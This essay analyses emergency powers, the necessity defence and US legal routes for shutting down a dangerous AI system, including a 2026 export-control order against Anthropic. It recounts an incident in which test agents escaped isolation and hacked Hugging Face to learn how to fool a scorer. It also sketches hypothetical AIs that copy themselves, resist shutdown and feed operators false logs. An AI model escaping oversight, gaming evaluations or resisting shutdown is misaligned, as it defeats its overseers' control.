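# Emergency Powers and the Necessity Defence for Preventing an AI Catastrophe

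## What are emergency powers and necessity, and how did AI raise the question?

Emergency powers are those a constitution or statute gives the executive for use only in an emergency. They usually let it shorten or skip ordinary procedure. A government might use them to close its ports during an epidemic or take over a factory in wartime. Necessity is a related but separate defence, in which a person or state that broke a rule argues afterwards that breaking it was the only way to avert something worse. Lawyers developed both ideas for dangers such as fires, floods, wars and epidemics. The question is whether they also fit AI systems, which might do grave harm faster than a legislature or court normally acts.

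In each case somebody acts without normal authorization, meaning the statute, court order, agreement from another state or United Nations Security Council resolution that the law ordinarily requires first.

### Four claims that sound alike

People use the words "emergency" and "necessity" for at least four different claims.

| Claim | In plain words | Who makes it | Who judges it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
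| Emergency powers | "The law gives me special powers in an emergency." | A president, minister or agency | The legislature sets the terms before the act; the official applies them; courts and the legislature can review the result |
| State of exception | "The law does not bind me in an emergency." | A government | The government itself, at the time; courts, parliaments and voters may pass judgment later |
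| Necessity defence | "I broke the criminal law but should not be punished." | A defendant in a criminal trial | A judge or jury, after the act |
| Plea of necessity | "My state breached an obligation but should not be held responsible." | A state answering a complaint | An international court or tribunal if one has jurisdiction, otherwise other states; after the act |

Emergency powers, unlike the necessity defence, give officials permission in advance. The legislature decides in general terms what counts as an emergency and what an official may do about it, and the official decides whether a particular event qualifies. Outside review tends to come after the official has acted. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, a company could ask the government to reconsider a shutdown order and go to a federal appeals court, but the request for reconsideration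 would not suspend the order.

In a state of exception, a government suspends ordinary legal limits on its own action, citing an emergency. No statute defines what counts as such an emergency, so nobody has the agreed job of checking whether the facts qualify. A parliament may ratify the act or a court may condemn it, but only after the government has acted. Theorists disagree about whether a legal order can accommodate such a claim.

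The necessity defence is available to individuals. Its best-known American version is the "choice of evils" defence in the Model Penal Code, a model statute from which many US states have borrowed. According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the defendant must have believed the conduct was necessary to avoid harm, the harm avoided must be greater than the harm the broken law aims to prevent, and the legislature must not have plainly ruled the defence out. The judge or jury decides at trial which harm was greater. Hawaii's version, in the *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, adds that the harm must be imminent, meaning close enough, in time or in certainty, to justify exceptional action now. This requirement is a major difficulty when the danger is AI. Someone who wrecks a data centre to stop an AI system would find out only afterwards in court, perhaps a year later,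 whether the defence applies.

The plea of necessity belongs to states. In the glossary of the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, it covers a situation in which violating international law is the only means of protecting an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, sets the conditions. A successful plea gives only temporary relief: the obligation survives, and the state must comply again once the peril has passed. Nor is there always a judge. As Vidmar (2015), in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, points out, international law has no central court with compulsory jurisdiction, so in many disputes the only verdict is whether other governments protest. (The ICRC also warns against confusing this plea with "military necessity",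 a separate concept from the law of war.)

One event can produce several of these claims. Suppose a minister sends police to seize a company's servers without statutory authority. The government may say that the emergency released it from the law. If prosecutors later charge the minister, the minister's lawyers may raise the necessity defence. If the seizure also broke a treaty with the company's home state, the government may enter a plea of necessity under international law. One of these claims could succeed while the others fail.

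### Justification and excuse

Lawyers and philosophers divide defences into justifications and excuses. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Vidmar quotes, described the distinction in 1956. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies some or all responsibility for it.

Vidmar takes an example from the international lawyer Vaughan Lowe. A legal system wants to protect drivers who speed to hospital in an emergency. It can permit them to speed, so that they do nothing wrong, or it can keep the limit for everyone and excuse them by declining to prosecute. The driver goes free either way, but permission relaxes the rule itself, and more people may speed as a result. With an excuse, every speeder still breaks the rule, and someone then looks at each case.

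Whether an act is justified or only excused has practical consequences for anyone who helps. Kutoroff (2015), in *Emerging Voices*, gives the usual position that others may lawfully help with a justified act but not with an excused one, because an excuse is personal to whoever has it. An engineer who opens the server room for an intruder, or a state that lends an airfield for a raid on a foreign data centre, would therefore need a separate defence if the main actor has only an excuse.

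Whether necessity is a justification or an excuse varies between bodies of law. Hawaii's statute calls the defendant's conduct "justifiable", which makes the defence a justification. In international law, the classification of necessity as a defence for states is unsettled. Kutoroff observes that the Articles on State Responsibility speak of "precluding the wrongfulness" of an act, which is the language of justification. Vidmar thinks this language is a mistake for necessity, and holds that a state acting from necessity still does wrong but is not responsible for it.

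Whether necessity is an excuse or a justification matters because states make customary international law partly through what they do. Vidmar argues, about the use of force, that an excused breach cannot count towards a new customary permission. If that is right and necessity is an excuse, the first state to raid a foreign data centre could escape blame without setting a precedent for other states, whereas a justification would give the second state a much easier argument. Vidmar's view is attractive as policy because it keeps the underlying prohibition strong, but the wording of the Articles fits Kutoroff's reading better.

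An official who stays within a valid emergency power needs neither kind of defence, because they have broken no domestic rule. People who help carry out the official's order can rely on the power too.

### Why AI tempts people to act first

The feared catastrophes fall roughly into two groups. One is misuse, where people use AI to run cyberattacks or build chemical or biological weapons. The other is loss of control, where human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system. The legal scholar Jon Truby, whose argument the NUS Centre for International Law summarises in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, imagines a system that seeks resources, resists shutdown and protects its own objectives. Several researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that rogue AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches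 before disaster strikes*.

Speed is one reason to act without authorization. Powerful systems run across many computers, so there is, as Axios puts it, "no single plug to pull", and a system that copies itself may become harder to stop over time. Secrecy is another reason, because companies test their strongest models in private and an insider who sees the danger may be unable to show anyone the evidence in time. But secrecy also weakens the case for acting alone, since a person with access to only part of the evidence can easily be wrong and nobody else is in a position to notice. Truby fears this sort of fragmented reaction by single governments or companies, and wants a UN-backed plan with agreed triggers and one authorised channel for containment.

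### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main account. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

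*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows the scale most clearly. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents gathered on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. On 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

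No human told the agents to do this, and their motive was surprisingly minor. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack were among these. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models wanted the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but went ahead anyway.

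Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. For several days, then, a government that wanted to order a halt would not have known which company to order.

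Outsiders also could not have watched for the danger in advance, because the model that drove most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Even the independent investigation depended on the company's cooperation. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that, except where they flag it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

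The episode, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", is good evidence that containment can fail and that a developer can be slow to notice. It is weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its alert went off.

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to an episode in June, when the Commerce Department's use of export controls took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. The draft text is dated 13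 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the incident gave the sponsors an argument for a bill they had already drafted. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) described the June order as improvisation with a trade instrument that nobody had designed for AI, and added, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." By September senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026).

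### A scenario in four variants

In the Hugging Face case, the developer cooperated once it understood what had happened. The legal questions are harder when a developer refuses. In one hypothetical scenario, a testing institute in state A reports that an AI system is copying itself to outside servers and that its developer will not stop it. The copying has some basis in experiments. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said in a statement supporting the Lieu–Moran bill that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown. The developer's refusal is invented. The scenario does not specify how much harm the copies would do or how sure the institute is, because a real decision-maker would probably not know these things either.

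In variant 1, the servers are in A. A's government has police, courts and regulators with authority over the machines and the people who run them. It must find a legal power that covers the case and works fast enough. If it finds none and cuts off the servers' electricity anyway, it is claiming a state of exception.

In variant 2 the servers are in state B, which refuses to help. A's statutes and court orders give it no right to act on B's territory. A would normally need B's consent or, if it wanted to use force, a Security Council resolution. If A disables the servers remotely without either, it will probably have to plead necessity, and if it bombs them it also faces the UN Charter's prohibition on force.

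In variant 3, a private person or a rival laboratory acts alone, perhaps by breaking into the building or hacking the servers. Neither has emergency powers, so if a prosecutor brings charges, they would have to rely on the necessity defence. A rival laboratory also profits from the shutdown, which gives a jury a reason to doubt its account of the danger.

In variant 4, A releases its own advanced AI to disable such systems everywhere. This is a stabilizing deployment, the use of advanced AI by one state or company to stop others from building or running dangerous AI. A's AI would enter the computers of states that have no quarrel with A and may not know of the institute's report. There would also be the same doubts about whether anyone could recall this powerful system once A had released it.

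## What can a government already do to stop a dangerous AI system at home?

Suppose state A in variant 1, where the servers are on home soil, is the United States, and its officials want to stay within the law. They could ask a judge for an order against the developer, but the system would keep copying itself while they waited. Emergency statutes look quicker, but Congress wrote most of them decades ago to deal with foreign enemies, wartime factories, radio stations and power shortages, and officials would have to stretch them to cover a running AI system.

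### What a declaration of emergency unlocks

The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so these powers come mainly from statutes. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, describes the broadest scheme, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which the president declares a national emergency to activate standby powers that Congress has placed in other laws. Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counts 137 provisions containing such powers, on subjects from troop deployments to farming. Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump's “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, gives the Brennan Center's count as 150 and adds that many of the provisions require a particular type of declaration.

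A president could declare an AI emergency on the day the testing institute's report arrived. As Kranz explains, the president only has to send a proclamation to Congress, publish it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and name the provisions the administration means to use. The Act does not define "national emergency", require findings of fact or provide for court review. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president continues it.

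Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act only activates powers in other statutes, which have their own conditions, so the declaration would not by itself shut down any servers. Some of the most useful powers, including export controls, do not require a declaration.

### Economic powers and the tariff ruling

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more than any other emergency statute. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. After declaring the emergency, the president may block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

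Both foreign elements are hard to establish in variant 1. A system that an American company built and runs on American servers is not obviously a foreign threat, and the servers may have no foreign owner. Government lawyers would look for a foreign connection, such as copies already running abroad or a foreign shareholder. The statute fits much better if a foreign customer rents the servers, because the president could then prohibit American data centres from dealing with that customer, and they would have to close the account. Agents still could not seize the machines. Goitein points out that IEEPA allows seizure only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from a foreign enemy.

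In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most imports. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation". The majority answered that "regulate" is one of nine verbs in the clause, all of which concern sanctioning foreigners or controlling foreign commerce, not raising revenue. It added that when Congress delegates its power to tax imports, it does so clearly and with limits.

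The ruling did not change the powers to block and prohibit. The Court cited a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as an example of normal use, and it declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. So a president could still forbid American firms from dealing with a foreign AI operator, but could not use IEEPA to put a tariff on imported AI chips.

The reasoning matters more for AI than the result. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs "clear congressional authorization" for a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that this part of the opinion does not bind other courts because no majority joined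 it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text, while the dissenters thought the text covered tariffs. A president might now claim that "direct and compel", another phrase in the same clause, lets the White House take over running an AI company. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would look for explicit permission, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have shown that they read the clause's list of verbs closely.

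An older case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, would help the government a little. It arose from the Iran hostage crisis, when President Carter suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran. The Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorize the suspension but upheld it anyway, partly because the statute indicated that Congress accepted broad executive action. The 2026 majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

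The tariff litigation was also slow. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided, more than a year after the president announced the first of them. A shutdown order with a weak legal basis might likewise take an AI system offline long before a court struck down the order. That delay helps a government if the danger is real, but leaves a company with little protection if the government is mistaken.

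### Factories and networks

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national-defence orders ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities for defence. The president can do this without declaring a national emergency. The Act is good at getting industry to produce things, so the government could use it to obtain chips or computing time for a defensive effort. A bold lawyer might argue that the president could allocate a data centre's entire capacity to defence work, leaving none for the dangerous system. That would be a very indirect way to shut the system down, and the company would surely contest it.

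The Act has been more useful for finding out what AI companies are doing. In a 2023 order, President Biden relied on it to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

One of the standby powers that most worry Goitein is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president shut down or take over communications facilities. The president can close radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency, but can close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A data centre connects to the outside world mainly through cables, so closing radio stations would not cut it off. If the president proclaimed a threat of war and closed whole networks, the order would also cut off many of the people trying to contain the system.

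### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

When the US government forced two leading AI models out of use in June 2026, it used export controls. The president declared no emergency.

The models were two versions of one underlying system. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, which carried safeguards for general use, that same week. It offered Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, only to selected users because of fears about cyberattacks. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, the department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

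CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

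Anthropic had no notice period, because the measure took effect on the day of the letter, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the letter did not specify the security concern, ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release.

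#### The legal basis

The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

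Whether the regulations cover an AI model depends on what Commerce meant to control. In Rozenshtein's view, they best fit a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, because the weights are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed to fix the problem.

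Commerce could instead have targeted dangerous outputs. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and detailed help with a cyberattack tool arguably qualifies. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such outputs, which was the point in dispute.

The broadest theory, that any remote use of a model is an export, is also the weakest. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend them to remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. Rozenshtein still calls the legal authority plausible. That seems right for an order confined to weights, but it seems to overstate the authority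 for the order that Anthropic described.

#### The dispute over the evidence

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports the government's account, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that a jailbreak of Fable could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns.

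Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. The government had known about these before the release, and they were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, the company added that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI safety institute and other outside groups had all tested Fable before launch, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that broadly defeated its safeguards. It argued that if a narrow flaw were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

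The government's conduct towards Anthropic makes the government's account harder to trust. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't show that the jailbreak was harmless, but it does mean that outsiders had to choose between the accounts of two interested parties, with no neutral finding to rely on.

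#### How the order ended

Commerce relented in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a select group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted for the moment (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). This order makes sense if Commerce was worried about who could reach the model, because it could check a short list of customers but not the general public.

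On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed export licences, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Baran reports that in return the company promised to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give the government new frontier models to test before release, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

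The settlement did not resolve the factual dispute, because Lutnick's letter was based on Anthropic's promises and a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. But it changed the company's position, because by July Anthropic had promised to undergo government testing before release, which had been voluntary at the start of June, and the government could take its best models off the market again.

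Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined process for doing so. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly asked for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

The June order is a weaker precedent for variant 1 than it looks. It worked within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers and obeyed. A developer that refused would risk penalties, but its system would keep running in the meantime. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans, and the same order would then not have shut the system down. There is also a gap if a system sends its own weights to a server abroad. This would look like a textbook export of controlled technology,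 except that no person would have decided to make it.

### Emergency powers that keep the electricity on

Officials who cannot stop the software might try to control its power supply. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy issue emergency orders over electricity that last up to 90 days. Kranz notes that the department can use this authority without a presidential declaration, and that a declaration alone does not activate it.

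In practice, the department has used section 202(c) to keep power stations running. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its planned closure, citing a shortage of electricity in the region. By the end of the year it had issued similar orders for five more plants. Disconnecting a customer that threatens no blackout would be a very different use of the provision. The government would have a stronger argument if the AI system were attacking the grid.

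The power-plant orders also show that emergency claims can help AI grow. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use any lawful emergency authority to speed up energy projects, from leasing land to generating power. He warned in the declaration that supply would get worse because of demand from "the next generation of technology". The Interior Department then created fast-track environmental reviews for energy projects, and the Energy Department cited a forecast of "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI" in its second order for the Campbell plant. Keeping Campbell open for the first 90 days cost a net $53 million.

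Goitein doubts that there was an emergency, given how much oil and gas the country exports. The declaration supports that doubt because it left out wind, solar and electricity storage, which a president who feared a shortage would probably have included. A president can use emergency statutes to speed up AI development as well as to restrain it, and might do so if the main danger seemed to be too little computing power or a rival country's lead.

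### Could officials cut the power?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examined whether American officials could cut off an AI system's electricity. It concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". The report places a power cut last among six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

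| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts and passwords that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
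| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force its disconnection from networks | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data-centre operator | Officials must reach many private firms and miss none, under ill-suited or untested law |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

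In variant 1, rung 3 has already failed, because the developer refuses and copies are spreading. Much then depends on who runs the data centre. An operator that only rents space to the developer has little reason to protect it and might shut the system down after a phone call. If the operator refuses too, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court, and that the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

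Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains part of the legal difficulty. Electricity law was not designed for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site, or for a site whose computers endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the system could copy itself elsewhere while the lawyers argued. This reading of the law is largely untested, and it may underestimate how quickly judges can act, since they can grant temporary orders within a day when the evidence is strong. The institute in variant 1 would need to have such evidence ready.

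There are also practical obstacles. Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, since in two recent events data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect.

Colgan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which no one is in a good position to obey an order. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account. The original developer has no control over the adapted system, and the firm sees nothing wrong because the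 system supplies it with false logs. As in this example, the failures on the ladder may happen together, because a system acting to avoid shutdown would try to cause all of them.

The report argues that bills and policy proposals do not yet solve this problem because they cover who may decide to stop a system but include too little detail on how to carry out that decision. The Anthropic order avoided the problem only because the company carried it out itself.

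A power cut is useful in a fairly narrow range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on machines that officials can identify. It will probably fail if the system can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order, as the copying in variant 1 suggests it might. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatens civilisation.

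## May a government act outside the law to prevent a catastrophe?

Suppose the developer and the data centre in variant 1 both refuse to act, and government lawyers can find no statute that applies. The energy secretary could still order the utility to disconnect the servers and send federal agents to switch off the backup generators. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than three centuries about whether an official may ever break the law in this way, and courts have ruled on several similar real cases.

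### Locke's burning house

The classic defence is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke defined "prerogative" as the ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's direction, and sometimes against it. For example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but if the house next door is burning, demolition may save the rest. Locke argued that legislators cannot foresee every accident and that a parliament is too large and slow to deal with one as it happens, so the executive needs discretion until the legislature can conveniently meet.

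That last condition makes Locke's argument depend on the legislature's absence. The US Congress can assemble within days, so his reasoning would justify an order on the night of the institute's report much better than months of control over AI companies without a statute.

Locke judged prerogative by whether it served the people's good, but he admitted that there is "no judge on earth" if ruler and people disagree. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt. The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, objects that Locke's account gives rulers the benefit of the doubt and treats the public as having agreed in advance. Locke himself warned that when a good ruler breaks the law for good reasons, a worse successor will cite the precedent to claim the same power as a right. *The Captured Exception*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, applies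 this warning to AI, arguing that even if the company's model really was as dangerous as a spreading fire, the next government may choose its target for other reasons.

The decision also looks easier in the fire example than it would be in variant 1. Neighbours can see a fire and know that it can spread to the next house, while the energy secretary would have a technical report that few people could check.

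### Schmitt and Agamben on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He reasoned that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and that nobody can list in advance every way it might break down. No rule can therefore settle whether an emergency exists or what it requires. Somebody has to decide, and Schmitt concluded that whoever does so stands above the rules. On this view, the energy secretary's lawyers don't need to find a statute that authorises action.

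*The Captured Exception* interprets the order against Anthropic in Schmitt's terms. The president had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models only days before, and the essay concludes that the government avoided a general rule to stay free to decide case by case. This goes too far. Commerce may have stretched its power, but it used a licensing system that Congress had created and did not claim to be above the law.

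Schmitt's conclusion does not follow from his premise either. A constitution cannot list every emergency, but it can set who may declare one, how long the declaration lasts and who can end it. In a 1952 opinion, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court compared how countries had done this. In France only parliament could grant the government a "state of siege", and parliament could end it. In Germany the president could suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement. German governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights for good. Gross thinks Schmitt's theory is somewhat useful for describing how governments behave but not for deciding how they should.

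The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* (2005) that the exception has become an ordinary way of governing. In his account, governments, including democratic ones, issue measures that have the force of law without being laws, and the emergency never fully ends. American export controls give his argument some support, since presidents renewed a declared emergency to keep them in force for years after their statute lapsed in 2001.

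The usual objection to Agamben is that he treats very different measures as the same. A 90-day electricity order under a statute and indefinite detention without trial are both exceptions to normal procedure, but only the detention puts a person beyond the law's protection. Because his theory counts against both, an official cannot use it to decide which one to refuse. The theory can also lead its followers to dismiss real dangers. In February 2020 Agamben wrote of the "invention" of an epidemic in Italy, and within weeks Covid had overwhelmed hospitals in Lombardy.

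### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a political community may override the moral rule against deliberately attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a term he borrowed from Churchill. The danger must be imminent, it must threaten something as terrible as conquest by the Nazis, and there must be no other way to prevent it. Walzer thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have met this test early in the Second World War, when Britain had few other ways to fight back, but not later, when most of the bombing took place.

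Absolutists reply that an innocent person's right not to be killed does not weaken as the number of people at risk goes up. This is hard to maintain in extreme cases. Gross recounts that the legal philosopher Charles Fried defended absolute rights but conceded that it would be "fanatical" to insist on them where killing one innocent person might save a whole nation. Other critics ask why a state may kill innocent people to survive when an individual may not. I think the most serious worry is a practical one, that frightened leaders easily believe their own emergency is supreme.

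Human extinction would be at least as bad as anything Walzer had in mind. But the institute in variant 1 has reported only that a system is copying itself and has not estimated the harm, so the danger may be neither imminent nor supreme. However, the energy secretary's proposal to disconnect servers would interfere with property and contracts, which is far less serious than bombing a city, so the moral case for it can be much weaker than Walzer's test demands. The case would have to be stronger if the same building runs hospital systems.

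### Deference or legality

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts should defer to the executive in an emergency. They argued that governments must trade some liberty for security, and that the executive is better placed to judge how much because it has more information than judges and can act faster and in secret. Judges are therefore unlikely to improve the result by intervening. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they added that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president far more than law does.

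Their argument about speed applies well to AI, but their argument about knowledge does not. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI held the decisive evidence. Public opinion is also a weak restraint when the evidence is a confidential test of an unreleased model.

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he warned against "legal black holes", where officials act free of any legal control, and "grey holes", where some legal procedure exists but is too weak to restrain them. He thinks grey holes are worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful. His remedy is to design institutions that can apply the law under pressure, such as a British tribunal for immigration cases involving national security, where security-cleared lawyers can challenge secret evidence. For AI, this might mean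 a court with technical advisers, on call overnight to hear the institute's evidence.

Vermeule replied in 2009 that American administrative law is full of black and grey holes and cannot do without them. Such holes do exist, but that is not a reason to add more. According to *The Captured Exception*, for example, the export-control statute exempts decisions from the ordinary federal rules on judicial review, so Anthropic would have had trouble contesting the June letter in court.

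Dyzenhaus's position is weakest during the emergency itself. If nobody has set up the special court, the energy secretary must either obey the law while the AI system spreads or stretch a statute to cover the shutdown. Stretching the statute creates a grey hole, where legal limits exist in form but barely constrain the government.

### Gross: break the law and admit it

Gross argues that the safer way out of that dilemma is to keep the rule strict and accept that an official may occasionally break it. He predicts that officials who face a disaster will do what they think necessary, whether or not it is legal. If lawmakers or judges loosen the rules to allow this, the looser rules tend to outlast the disaster and spread to ordinary cases.

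Gross gives the example of a prisoner who has certainly planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and refuses to say where. He would keep an absolute ban on torture. He expects the police to torture the prisoner anyway, and requires them to admit it publicly, explain their reasons and submit to the public's judgment.

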